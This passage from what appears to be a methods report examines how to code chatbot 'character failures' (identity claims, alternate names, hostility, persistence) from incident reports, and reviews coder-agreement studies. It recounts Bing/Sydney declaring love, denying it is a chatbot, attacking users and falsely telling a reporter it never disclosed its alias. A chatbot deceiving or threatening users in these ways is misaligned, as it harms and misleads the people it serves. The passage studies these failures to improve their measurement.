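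The answers about departure and duration can still help an engineer narrow down the cause. When a chatbot speaks as someone else, the engineer has reason to check whether its description was missing from the instructions, as Paul's was. If the departure began late in a long conversation, the engineer could test whether keeping the conversation shorter prevents it. If the chatbot repeats a wrong dosage for ten turns, the engineer has reason to check the facts the pharmacy supplied, and a stronger description of the chatbot's personality would be unlikely to help.

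### Recording the markers without a label

A database could also record the individual markers without an overall verdict, so that readers can apply whichever rule they prefer. They couldn't do this if it recorded only a label, which doesn't show which markers were present, or a total, which treats all markers as interchangeable.

Fried and Nesse argue that adding up depression symptoms ignores important differences between them. In one study of 3,703 outpatients, sad mood accounted for 20.9 per cent of the explained variation in how impaired people were, while sleeping too much accounted for 0.9 per cent. A total can also conceal the effects of treatment, because antidepressants can cause insomnia and fatigue, which both count towards the score. Similarly, if an update stopped a chatbot from threatening its users but led it to claim that it was human, its marker total would stay the same.

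People also give labels more authority than the evidence supports. *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* quotes a 1990 complaint by Frances and colleagues that many people treated the DSM's criteria as real entities, although most rested on expert opinion. Readers could easily make the same mistake with a published count of "character failures".

A single label also works poorly for incidents that belong in two categories, such as the nurse who appears once. Psychiatrists often face this problem, since about 45 per cent of diagnosed patients meet the criteria for more than one disorder, according to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*.

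Researchers need shared terms for what they study. A participant in the St. Louis work recalled that within two years of publication, researchers "were now all speaking the same language". If a database doesn't classify its cases, many readers will probably count the markers themselves. That amounts to an any-two rule that nobody has written down or checked for double counting. A reasonable compromise is to publish each marker, the number of turns affected and the answer to the departure question as separate fields. Anyone who reports a total of character failures should state which rule they used.

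## What can a coder see in an incident report?

Separate fields are only useful if coders can fill them in, and the rules proposed so far ask for a good deal of evidence:

- For persistence, a coder needs a run of consecutive chatbot turns and the user's messages in between, which show whether the user invited the stance.
- For an identity claim, the coder needs the chatbot's exact words and the question they answered. "I feel for you" and "I feel pain" are very different claims.
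- For an alternate name, the coder needs to know where the name first came up and who used it.
- For hostility, the coder needs the user's preceding messages, in case the user had asked for abuse.
- For the departure question, the coder needs the deployer's instructions, or another document that sets out the assigned character.

The table gives rough judgements of how much of this each kind of source usually contains.

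| Source | Consecutive turns | Exact wording | First use of a name | User's preceding messages | Deployer's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shared conversation link | Yes, up to the moment of sharing | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
| Screenshot | One or two | Yes, if genuine | Seldom | Sometimes | No |
| News excerpt | Seldom | Only for quoted lines | Seldom | Sometimes, in paraphrase | Seldom |
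| Court filing | Sometimes, as chosen by one side | Only for quoted lines | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| One-sentence database summary | No | No | No | No | No |

Bing Chat is unusual because its instructions leaked. For most products, a coder has at best a general specification from the developer, which doesn't include the instructions a particular deployer added.

A source can be good evidence that an incident happened but poor evidence for the markers. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) advises editors to base a new entry on a primary public document, such as a court filing or a regulator's notice, if a usable one exists. It ranks firsthand social media posts fourth and warns against screenshots that can't be traced to their origin. That order makes sense for establishing that an event happened, but a complete chat log posted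 by its owner would often be better evidence for the markers than a lawsuit, in which lawyers quote the exchanges that help their client.

Atherton and McGregor also ask for descriptions of about 500 characters, without long lists of examples. Short descriptions help people find incidents but leave out most of what a coder needs.

A short summary can even reverse how an incident is coded. In the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, a language model writes the titles and summaries, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. One entry, *ChatGPT Escalates to Abusive Language in Hostile Conversations, Study Finds*, covers Tantucci and Culpeper's study of parking disputes. It describes ChatGPT as turning abusive "when exposed to sustained hostility" but leaves out that ChatGPT was writing other people's lines.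 A coder with only this summary would probably record hostility towards the user, which the study doesn't support.

### Gaps that editors cannot fill

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed the problems they had met in cataloguing more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable. Outsiders can't get some facts, and others are lost for good, for example because the system's logs were poor or somebody destroyed them. They expect gaps even where the law requires companies to report incidents.

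A chatbot incident report can be missing both records that still exist and evidence that was never produced. xAI may still have the Grok posts that disappeared from X, so a coder could in principle ask for them. But no log can show what Gemini would have written next if Reddy had asked another question.

Paeth and colleagues also found it hard to date and separate incidents spread over time. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, families were wrongly accused of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm's role began or when the harm ended, and an editor could count the scandal as one incident or as one per family. Journalists can make this worse by merging several events into one story and dropping the details that would separate them.

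The Bing conversations of February 2023 are a small example of the same problem. Incident 477 has a single date, 14 February, the day of Roose's conversation, but one of its reports covers a conversation at least two days later. Bing's threats to users have their own entry, Incident 503, which includes The Register's *Microsoft's new AI BingBot berates users and lies* (2023). The AI Incident Database puts the quarrel over what year it was in another entry. The Verge's *Microsoft limits Bing chat to five replies* (2023) appears under Incident 468, which concerns factual accuracy. A coder who opened only Incident 477 would miss much of the evidence for hostility.

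According to Paeth and colleagues, the database's core editing method did not explicitly deal with uncertainty in 2024, and left it to the classification schemes built on top of the database. Atherton and McGregor go somewhat further in the current guide, telling editors to use words such as "reportedly" where the facts are in doubt, and to date an ongoing episode from the first harm if no single harmful event can be dated. Editors can also explain a doubtful date or a disputed attribution in a note, but Atherton and McGregor ask them to do so sparingly, so the lack of a note doesn't mean the editor was certain.

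### Known, potential or not determinable

One of those classification schemes has a method that coders could adapt. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes a way to label the technical causes of AI failures, which outsiders seldom know. Annotators mark the relevant passages in a report, attach a cause to them, label it "known" or "potential" to show their confidence, and write down their reasoning. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a "known" failure as one that almost certainly contributed to the incident and a "potential" failure as one that probably did.

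In the first 41 incidents, 51 per cent of the labels were "potential". If Pittaras and McGregor had accepted only near-certain labels, they would have discarded about half of their data.

For the four markers and the departure question, the labels could work like this:

- Known: the record contains the words and the context that the marker's rule requires.
- Potential: the record describes or partly quotes the behaviour, and the rule is probably met.
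- Not determinable: the record gives too little evidence either way.

This proposed adaptation would apply "known" and "potential" to a marker's absence as well as its presence. Pittaras and McGregor label only causes that annotators think were at work, so a missing label could mean either that an annotator rejected the cause or that the report had no information about it. This difference matters for the markers because "the chatbot was not hostile" and "there are too few quotes to tell" can lead to different verdicts.

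As in the original scheme, coders would need to give a supporting passage and a short reason for each code. For "not determinable", the reason should include whether someone probably has the missing material, since it may be worth asking them for it.

Pittaras and McGregor's annotators look up earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose and use their labels to help infer the cause of a new one. This is reasonable for causes, but coders should not do it when recording what a chatbot did. If a coder recorded an alternate name because earlier Bing incidents had contained one, the database would soon appear to show that Bing always renamed itself.

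### Incident 477, coded three times

Roose's conversation shows how much the codes depend on which source the coder reads. A coder could read the database's description first, then the six attached reports, and finally the transcript.

The AI Incident Database's *Bing Chat Tentatively Hallucinated in Extended Conversations with Users* is described in 23 words. According to early testers, Bing Chat tended to make up facts and "emulate emotions through an unintended persona" in extended conversations. A long conversation may contain only one strange reply, so "extended" doesn't establish that the behavior lasted. "Emulate emotions" suggests claims about feelings, but none are quoted. The description doesn't include a name or mention hostility, though a text this short could easily leave them out. "Unintended persona" might mean only a change of manner, which isn't enough for the departure rule.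 Every code is therefore "not determinable".

The six reports are Roose's column, an interview and a news article from the Washington Post, a piece from Vice, a post by Microsoft and an article from CNET. Most of the evidence about Roose's conversation comes from his column, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023). He quotes the line "I'm Sydney, and I'm in love with you" and says the chatbot kept returning to love however hard he tried to change the subject.

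This makes persistence likely but doesn't quite establish it. Two of the replies he quotes came while he was arguing about his marriage, which counts as an invitation under the proposed rule. Another came after the chatbot had helped him choose a rake, but the column leaves out the message before it. The column also omits the messages that led to the claim to be Sydney, so the identity claim and the name are "potential" too. It describes the quarrel only as the chatbot "pushing back when it grew uncomfortable", which is too vague to code as hostility.

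The transcript fills these gaps, and some of the details are surprising:

- Name: Roose used it first. His third message was "is it Sydney?", and the chatbot asked how he knew. The column mentions only that he asked for the code name and that Bing declined to give it. The marker still counts, because 41 replies later the chatbot used the name unprompted.
- Identity claim: The chatbot offered to tell Roose a secret, and he asked for something it had never told anyone. A strict coder might call this an invitation to reveal a hidden self. But four replies later, when Roose wrote that he liked it "as a chatbot", it answered that it was not a chatbot, which he hadn't suggested.
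- Persistence: Just before the last declaration of love, Roose had remarked that the chatbot seemed to want to talk about something else, which is close to an invitation. The answers about films and programming languages are much better evidence.
- Hostility: The attacks on Roose come in the 27th and 28th replies. He had provoked them by pressing the chatbot to go on with its dark fantasies, but he had not asked for abuse.

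The instructions that McGregor prints with the transcript required the chatbot to identify as Bing Search, so they settle whether it departed from its instructed identity. In the table, "known" and "potential" refer to whether each feature is present.

| Feature | Database description | Six attached reports | Transcript and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Not determinable | Potential | Known |
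| Identity claim | Not determinable | Potential | Known |
| Alternate name | Not determinable | Potential; the chatbot seems to have introduced it | Known; Roose introduced it |
| Hostility | Not determinable | Not determinable | Known, but provoked |
| Departure | Not determinable | Potential | Known |

Even a full transcript can have small gaps. McGregor's copy has only short descriptions in place of the three replies that Bing's filter deleted, and it ends before three closing questions that Roose quotes in his column. None of the codes depends on the missing text.

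### Two conversations in one entry

The attached reports also include a conversation with quite different codes. The Washington Post's *The new Bing told our reporter it ‘can feel or think things’* (2023) prints an interview conducted after Roose's article appeared. When the reporter, Hamza Shaban, mentioned that he was a journalist too, the chatbot replied that it felt "betrayed and angry". It kept complaining after he proposed starting again, and later rated the conversation three out of ten.

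Persistence is known to be present here. Whether hostility is present depends on whether accusing someone of deception counts as an attack. This uncertainty comes from the codebook rather than the evidence, so the coder should explain it in the written reason instead of using the label "potential". The chatbot's claims to have feelings don't count, because Shaban had asked how it felt and whether it could feel.

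The name the chatbot uses for itself is the most instructive code. The article's introduction describes a combative presence "that calls itself Sydney". But when Shaban asked whether it identified as Sydney, the chatbot said Sydney was only an internal alias and that it identified as Bing Search. It also told him that it had not disclosed the alias to Roose, which is plainly false. In the printed interview, the chatbot does not depart from its assigned character, although the interview is filed in the database with one of the clearest departures on record.

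Coders who pool the reports in an entry can combine details from different conversations into one that never took place. For Incident 477, they could take the name from Roose's column and the hostility from *Microsoft’s AI Chatbot is Going off the Rails* (2023), in which the chatbot calls a German student, Marvin von Hagen, a threat to its security and privacy. The result would be right for Roose's conversation, but only by coincidence, because the evidence of hostility comes from a different one. It is safer to code each conversation separately and let one incident contain several.

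### What gets reported and what gets lost

Journalists tend to quote the strangest lines, which makes identity claims and hostility look more common and less prompted than they were. For example, Bing said it wanted to be alive after Roose asked it to tap into its "shadow self", as Document Journal (2023) pointed out. The transcript shows that Roose also asked it to be as unfiltered as possible, and that Bing began by describing its answer as an experiment and not the real Bing. The line therefore doesn't count under the proposed rule, although it looks like an uninvited identity claim when quoted alone.

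Sceptical articles can have the same problem. Vice's *Bing Is Not Sentient, Does Not Have Feelings, Is Not Alive* (2023) argues against reading emotions into Bing's output. It quotes the chatbot as writing that it thought it was sentient but couldn't prove it, and omits the message that prompted this.

When an article leaves out dull turns, a coder can overestimate or underestimate how long a behavior persisted. If the article puts three hostile lines in a row, they look like consecutive turns even if ordinary answers came between them. If it prints only the most striking line, a stance that lasted for an hour can look like a single outburst. Roose's column included the search question about a rake, which showed that the chatbot could still answer such a question normally, but a shorter article might well have left it out.

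Deletion tends to remove the worst material. The AI Incident Database records that a user named Seth Lazar posted a recording in which, by his account, Bing threatened him and then deleted its message. Without the recording, a coder would have had only his word for the threat. Hostility is therefore probably undercounted where a filter removes replies soon after they appear. Later deletions, such as those of Grok's posts, mostly affect evidence of persistence and names, because the thread is lost even if a screenshot of the hostile line survives.

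The database's threshold for inclusion also affects what a coder sees. Atherton and McGregor advise editors that a false or offensive chatbot reply is not automatically an incident, and that they should look for signs such as repeated harmful interaction or psychological injury. This rule is sensible for a collection of harms, but a lasting stance will meet it more easily than a single nasty reply, and a character failure that bothers nobody may not be included at all. Persistence is therefore likely to be more common among database entries than among all conversations in which a chatbot misbehaves.

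A set of reports also cannot show how often the markers occur in ordinary use. Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi told WFAE (2023) that the company's handful of strange cases came "out of many, many thousands". He had an interest in making the problem sound small, but even many news stories would not have disproved his claim.

Selective reporting can also create or hide a connection between markers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 10,000 conversations contain hostility, 100 contain an identity claim, and the two are unrelated, so that one conversation contains both. If the press reports every conversation with either marker, a coder will see

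100 + 100 − 1 = 199 incidents

and only one will have both markers, as though they avoided each other. If the press reports only the conversation that has both, they will seem to go together every time. Neither impression would be true of the 10,000 conversations. A coder who wants to know whether the markers reinforce each other needs a sample that nobody chose for its strangeness.

Finally, a report's wording can influence how a coder classifies the incident. Incident 477 has "hallucinated" in its title, which might lead a coder to look for false facts, and "persona" in its description, which might lead them to look for a second character. Roose refers to "a kind of split personality" in his column before he quotes any of the conversation. A coder who expects a new character may start to read an ordinary "I feel" as an identity claim and a code name as a new self.

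The word "isolated" is misleading in a different way. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* reports that Bing compared a reporter named O'Brien to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and adds that this "was not an isolated example". The phrase means that other testers also had strange conversations, but a hurried coder could take it to mean that the chatbot stayed hostile to O'Brien for several turns.

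Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to let a source's headline decide where an incident begins and ends, and the same caution applies to coding the markers. Coders should code the transcript, if there is one, before they read the headline or the database's description. If there is only an article, someone else could first remove the headline and words such as "persona". Language models that do the coding may need the same precaution. For example, a tool from MIT has a model classify incidents from the database's raw reports, which include anything a journalist wrote about a "split personality".

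## How well do coders agree on comparable judgements?

Two coders can read the same complete transcript and code it differently. When a chatbot writes that it feels betrayed, one may see an attack on the user and the other only a complaint. No published study appears to have measured how often coders disagree on the four markers, so any estimate has to come from similar tasks, such as sorting AI incidents, labelling a chatbot's errors or judging whether it has presented itself as human.

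### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two coders give the same answer. It flatters them, because people answering at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each answer. Suppose two coders read 100 transcripts and record whether the chatbot was hostile to the user. Both answer yes for 20 transcripts and no for 60. They disagree about the other 20, and each coder says yes to ten of those. Each has then answered yes 30 times and no 70 times, so

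Pₑ = 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

They agreed on 80 per cent of the transcripts, but that is only about half of the possible improvement on chance.

Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more coders. Krippendorff's alpha instead compares the disagreement between coders with the amount expected if all their answers were shuffled at random among the items. Alpha is 1 if the coders never disagree and 0 if they disagree as much as the shuffled answers would. It works with any number of coders and with missing answers, and on a rating scale it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

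Nobody can calculate how high these figures should be. According to Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Krippendorff's convention allows firm conclusions above 0.80 and only tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) uses a more generous convention. Three people labelled conversations with chatbots and reached a kappa of 0.62, which the paper calls "substantial" and good enough to proceed. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), however, describes anything below 0.67 as poor. A sensible threshold would depend on the use. More disagreement is acceptable in a rough count of incidents than in a public statement that a particular company's chatbot changed character.

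### Agreement on AI incidents

Jiao and colleagues studied 1,331 reported incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD's incident monitor. After a pilot round, two team members independently coded each remaining incident. On a random sample of 150, compared before any discussion, alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode (how the system went wrong). Kappa was 0.58 for a flag that marked a plausible worst case when the report didn't confirm harm. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat their findings about failure modes as provisional.

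This order makes sense because a report usually describes the harm, but the coder often has to infer the failure mode and imagine the worst case. The coders had the most trouble telling a breach of social norms from a breach of regulations, and improper use from malicious use.

Coders also found it hard to agree on causes in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of conflicts between programmers and the AI agents working for them. Two researchers chose exactly the same label 78 per cent of the time overall, but only 65 per cent for the cause and 71 per cent for the severity of the damage. These are raw percentages, so they can't be compared with kappas. The lower agreement on causes supports recording what a chatbot did separately from any theory about why it did it.

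Wei and Zhou (2022), in *AI Ethics Issues in Real World*, report much higher agreement on 150 cases, mainly from the AI Incident Database. Their average alpha was 0.94, and they agreed perfectly on 12 of 21 categories. Many of these were easy to recognise, since a report on a self-driving car nearly always mentions the car. The exception was "AI recruitment", at 0.44. One coder used it for cases in which an AI system decided to dismiss employees, while the other put those under "AI supervision". A one-line rule in the codebook on where to put dismissals could have settled this. The coders also met regularly to refine their coding, which may explain some of the agreement.

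Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues developed a reporting scheme for AI security incidents, described in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2026). Three of them used it to code five incidents. Because the coders could write open-ended tags, the team measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags two coders share by the total number of different tags they used. If one coder assigns A, B and C and another assigns B, C and D, they share two of four tags and score 0.5.

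The human coders' overlap averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, while ChatGPT's overlap with them was about 0.55. The index does not correct for chance, so 0.71 is not equivalent to a kappa of 0.71. The sample of five incidents is also very small. The coders disagreed most about harm, and Bieringer and colleagues point out that two of them had much less background in that subject than the third.

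### Do better records produce better agreement?

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 serious incidents in a Microsoft service that runs language models for customers, with far more information than outsiders have. Five engineers each labelled the causes of about 31 incidents as infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) or operations. When the team relabelled a random sample of 31, about 90 per cent of the labels matched, and kappa was 0.89 (interval 0.75 to 1.00).

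The interval is wide because the sample is small. About 60 per cent of all the incidents fell into one category and 20 per cent into another, so chance agreement would be roughly 0.42. A kappa of 0.89 then corresponds to about two disagreements, and a third disagreement would have lowered it to about 0.83.

These engineers could consult system logs and the reports written after each incident, which may help explain why their agreement was high compared with the 0.67 that Jiao and colleagues obtained for failure modes from public reports. The Microsoft team also had only four categories, knew the system well and had revised its rulebook after a trial round, all of which could also have contributed.

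It also had a tie-break rule, under which coders chose the cause that appeared earliest in the summary when several contributed to an incident. This rule produces agreement whether or not the earliest cause was the most important. If a chatbot codebook similarly counted every "I feel" as an identity claim, coders would agree almost perfectly, but the results would be useless.

*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports a better test, which kept the question the same and varied the evidence. Coders decided whether a conversation with an AI had failed and whether the failure was visible. They agreed most when they had only a set of "signals" about the conversation (kappa = 0.84), less when they had both the signals and the transcript (0.77), and least when they had only the transcript (0.62).

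This is probably because the signals were already partly interpreted, whereas coders have to interpret a transcript entirely by themselves. A news article can also increase agreement, because two coders who read the same loaded phrase may both record a changed character. Access to the transcript should make the codes more accurate, but won't necessarily make coders agree more often.

Perfect agreement can be misleading for the same reason. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorted 50 AI failures into six classes and asked an outside engineer, whose research the paper cites, to classify 20 of them. The engineer matched all 20 labels, for a kappa of 1.00, but worked from prepared descriptions and didn't have to extract the facts from court filings and news stories. Twenty incidents are also too few to rule out some disagreement. Two coders who agree on 86 per cent of such incidents would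 still match on all 20 about once in twenty attempts, and their long-run kappa would be about 0.82.

### What makes a category easier to apply

The most useful experiment for anyone writing a codebook is in *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems* (Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues, 2021), which compared three sets of categories on the same 599 replies from three older Japanese chatbots. At least half of an earlier group of annotators had judged each reply inappropriate or possibly so. Two experts and ten crowd workers then labelled the type of error.

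One set of categories came from theory. It relied mainly on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, such as being relevant and giving the right amount of information. Another came from data, by grouping more than 1,500 comments that researchers had written about chatbot errors. The last combined the two. Agreement, measured with a version of Fleiss' kappa that allows several labels per reply, rose as follows:

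| Categories | Two experts | Ten crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Based on theory | 0.186 | 0.206 |
| Based on data | 0.362 | 0.427 |
| Combined | 0.567 | 0.488 |

The combined set separates errors of form from errors of content. A coder can often see an error of form without guessing at its cause. If a user asks what the chatbot eats and it answers that it likes sports, the reply isn't the kind of answer the question called for, so the coder marks "ignore question". Under the theory-based categories, coders had labelled similar replies "non-understanding" or "unclear intention", labels that require the coder to have some idea of what went on inside the system.

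With the theory-based categories, the crowd workers failed to reach a common answer on 473 replies. With the combined set, at least half of the workers agreed on 396 of those replies. Higashinaka and colleagues had developed the combined set on different conversations, so the improvement is unlikely to come from fitting the categories to the test. Even so, the experts' agreement score of 0.567 is below both of Krippendorff's thresholds.

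Some of the remaining disagreements came from judgements that still depended on the reader. In one conversation about getting used to death, the chatbot remarked that watermelons don't grow on trees. Some coders called this an abrupt change of topic. Others apparently sensed a connection, perhaps between death and growing trees, and marked the intention as unclear.

For the chatbot markers, this favours questions such as "Did the chatbot use another name for itself?" over "Did its personality change?" Other studies suggest further ways to improve a codebook:

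- Listing exclusions: After a disagreement, the programming-assistant study added a rule that merely asking for an equation did not count under its "Algebra" code. Two other disagreements arose because annotators had missed something in the conversation, which a second reader can catch but a better definition can't.
- Using broader categories: In *Coherence Collapse* (2026), a person labelled 100 failures by coding agents, and the study compared the labels with those of a fixed rule. Kappa was 0.80 with three categories, but 0.71 and 0.68 at two finer levels of detail.
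- Practising first: The two coders in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) labelled 40 conversation turns, discussed them and revised the codebook. On a fresh sample, kappa was at least 0.65 for ten of twelve fields.

In the last study, coders saw each turn with the two turns before it. That is enough context for many judgements about a single reply, but coders need to see more of the conversation to identify a stance that lasts three chatbot turns.

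### Claims to be human or to have feelings

The closest evidence on identity claims comes from the study of anthropomorphic, or human-like, behaviour in chatbots. Thirty-seven professional raters read 924 chatbot turns, with three raters for each turn, and recorded whether the chatbot showed particular human traits. These are the results for five traits that resemble identity claims:

| Trait | Average agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
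|---|---|---|
| Personal history | 87% | 0.616 |
| Physical embodiment | 85% | 0.415 |
| Emotions | 71% | 0.307 |
| Sentience | 69% | 0.274 |
| Desires | 77% | 0.233 |

Raters agreed most on claims of having a past, such as a childhood memory. They agreed much less on emotions and sentience, probably because ordinary politeness can suggest both.

The instructions may have lowered some of these figures. They described each exchange as a conversation between two people, and a person who writes a message is presumably sentient whatever it contains. Raters would probably agree more often if they were told that a chatbot wrote the replies and were given a rule excluding figures of speech. The raters in this study also saw only one user message with each reply, so they could not always tell whether the user had invited the claim.

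In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. They started with 53 codes and reduced them to 28, one of which applies when a chatbot misrepresents itself as sentient. Seven raters shared a sample of 560 messages, and three of them coded each message, using the three preceding messages as context. Fleiss' kappa was 0.613 across all codes.

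That pooled figure doesn't show how well the raters agreed on sentience. The conditions also favoured agreement, because the raters were members of the research team and knew the codebook. A model had already flagged half of the messages as examples of the relevant code, so there were plenty of positive cases.

Two teams could each have high internal agreement and still report very different numbers of identity claims if they use different rules. Moore and colleagues include "I believe in you, with every ounce of my soul" among the messages in which a chatbot claimed emotions or implied that it was sentient. A coder using the identity-claim rule proposed earlier would probably dismiss this as a figure of speech.

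### Hostility and changes of speaker

The evidence is thinnest for hostility, because none of these studies reports coder agreement separately for abuse aimed at a user. Higashinaka and colleagues had a relevant category, "lack of sociality", but published agreement only for each full set of categories. That category made up less than 2 per cent of the labels for each of the three older chatbots. It also combined insults to the user with hate speech about groups, so it would have covered both Gemini's threat to Reddy and Grok's antisemitic posts.

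Moore and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about violent language. Two of them read every user message that their model had flagged as expressing violent thoughts, and confirmed 82 of 133. For suicidal thoughts, they confirmed 69 of 81. These figures measure the model's false alarms on users' messages, not human agreement about a chatbot's hostility, but they suggest that violent words can be hard to interpret. The team also needed many revisions before the model could separate role-play from sincere statements. Coders will face the same difficulty when a chatbot writes insults for a character in a story.

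*Drift-Bench* (2026), a study of simulated users, gives some idea of whether coders can recognise who is speaking. Two annotators assigned one of five personas, such as "dependent" or "rational", to each of 198 responses. They agreed on 81 per cent of them (kappa 0.76). But they knew the five options in advance, while a coder reading about a chatbot failure has no such list and may have to recognise a character that nobody has described before.

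### Can language models do the coding?

Models can read far more transcripts than people can, and their agreement with people is often close to the agreement between people. In Moore and colleagues' study, the model's kappa against the human majority was 0.566, compared with 0.613 among the human raters. In the study of anthropomorphic behaviour, three models agreed with individual raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other. This is only weak evidence that the models are reliable where the human raters' alpha was below 0.3.

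The choice of test items can make a model coder look better. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* compared its model coders with human labels only on items where the two human coders had agreed. This gives a clear standard but leaves out the hardest cases, which anyone coding real incidents would also have to judge.

A model's consistency with itself is also weak evidence, because a model can misread a definition the same way every time. The models in the anthropomorphism study nearly always gave the same answer when asked the same question three times. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 0.52 on a measure of precision for sentience, while the other two models scored 0.79 and 0.81.

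Ding and colleagues tested how far two model judges agree by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 score 190 replies from 0 to 3 on how well they keep to an assistant's manner. The scores were identical for 61 per cent of replies and within one point for 94 per cent, but kappa was only 0.42. The scale requires fine distinctions. For example, two of the published replies open with the same sentence about not having personal preferences, but one scores 3 and the other 2.

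The judges agreed much more closely on averages. Both found that the assistant manner weakened by an average of 0.32 points across the 19 models they checked. But with only five replies in each condition, they disagreed about whether Claude Haiku 4.5 had drifted, with estimates of 0.80 and −0.20. When Ding and colleagues repeated the test with 250 replies, the estimates were 0.90 and 0.82. Some of the earlier difference arose because GPT-5 ran out of space before finishing its answers.

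Averages over hundreds of replies are therefore much more reliable than individual codes. This helps a researcher comparing chatbots, but it doesn't much help the editor of an incident database, who has to classify one conversation at a time.

Stronger models have since replaced all of these judges and can probably follow a clear rule more reliably, but they can't determine what an unclear rule was intended to mean. For example, Fraile Navarro's three model coders agreed about Paul only once the category depended on whom "I" referred to. Models may also share habits that lead them to the same mistake, so researchers should compare them with people as well as with each other.

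### Which markers should coders agree on most?

The following order is inferred from these studies, not measured. It assumes that trained coders have full transcripts and use the rules proposed in earlier sections.

1. Alternate name. A coder can search for the word and check whether the chatbot used it for itself. Tracing who introduced the name is slower but mostly factual. This is the only marker for which a kappa above 0.80 seems likely.
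2. Hostility towards the user. Threats and direct insults should cause little disagreement, and coders can usually identify the target. Sarcasm and accusations will be harder. This position depends on reasoning more than evidence, given the lack of figures for abuse.
3. Identity claims. Coders should agree fairly well about birthplaces, bodies and careers, and poorly about feelings. If a codebook recorded these as separate fields, claims to a human life might move up to second place.
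4. Persistence. Counting turns is easy, but coders must first decide what the stance is, whether each reply expresses it and whether the user invited it. If they agreed on each of these questions 90 per cent of the time, independently, they would agree on all three only 73 per cent of the time.

Coders could disagree about some of the details and still reach the same verdict on persistence. In Roose's conversation, for example, they could differ over several declarations of love and still find three that counted. This is less likely in shorter conversations. Agreement on gradual changes may also be low. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, kappa for a category called "the drift" stayed between 0.28 and 0.32 whether coders had the signals, the transcript or both.

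If coders worked from news reports instead of transcripts, the alternate name would probably no longer be the item they agree on most, because one coder may guess who introduced the name while another records "not determinable". They might then agree most on hostility, since an article about an insult usually includes the insult.

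## What trial would show whether coders can use these markers?

The ranking of the four markers by expected agreement is based on tasks from other studies. A fairly small trial could measure how well coders agree on these markers. The design below is a proposal, but most of its parts have precedents.

### Choosing the incidents

The organisers could draw incidents from the three databases that Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents. The study used 7,027 entries from the OECD's monitor, 1,478 from AIAAIC (a repository of AI and algorithmic controversies) and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. A proportional sample would be mostly OECD entries, so it is better to take a fixed number of chatbot incidents from each database. The study left in events that appeared in more than one database, but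 an agreement trial should include each event only once, so that the same judgement isn't counted twice.

A sample of 300 conversations could contain roughly equal numbers of three kinds:

- Suspected character failures, which somebody who will not be a coder has picked out because they seem to show at least one marker.
- Near-misses, such as role-play the user asked for, a product that correctly names its underlying model, or an interviewer that loses its temper but remains an interviewer.
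- Ordinary harmful outputs, such as a wrong dosage or a slur in a product description.

Sydney and MechaHitler belong in the training material, since many coders will already have an opinion about them. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) wrote most of their test cases themselves because doctors might have recognised published ones.

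Finding conversations is the hardest part, because few public incidents have both a full transcript and a news report. The organisers could ask users for their logs and, where no report exists, pay a journalist to write one from the transcript. Commissioned reports would probably be more careful than real ones, so the organisers should give the results for transcripts paired with real reports separately.

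### Codebook and training

The codebook would contain the rules proposed earlier, with clear examples, borderline examples and exclusions for each marker. Clear definitions and exclusions can help coders agree much more often. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled texts from 14 political science studies. When they labelled references to an adversary's domestic politics, their agreement was only about 0.27 on Krippendorff's alpha. They rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit exclusions and advice on mixed cases, then labelled the same 100 texts again, and their agreement rose to 0.64.

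Some of that improvement may have come from practice, and the three coders had also rewritten the rules. In the chatbot trial, the people who write the codebook should not be coders. Nakamura and colleagues also found that language models disagree with each other mostly on texts that people disagree on too, so the codebook's writers could easily find the passages where it needs work by running several models over spare transcripts.

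Coders would then practise on separate cases and take a test. The test can exclude careless coders, but those who pass may still disagree on difficult categories. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a review of security research, required 95 per cent on a 100-item test, and all 32 of its annotators passed. On one field, "evidence relation", they later agreed on only 74 per cent of 824 papers, with a kappa of 0.55.

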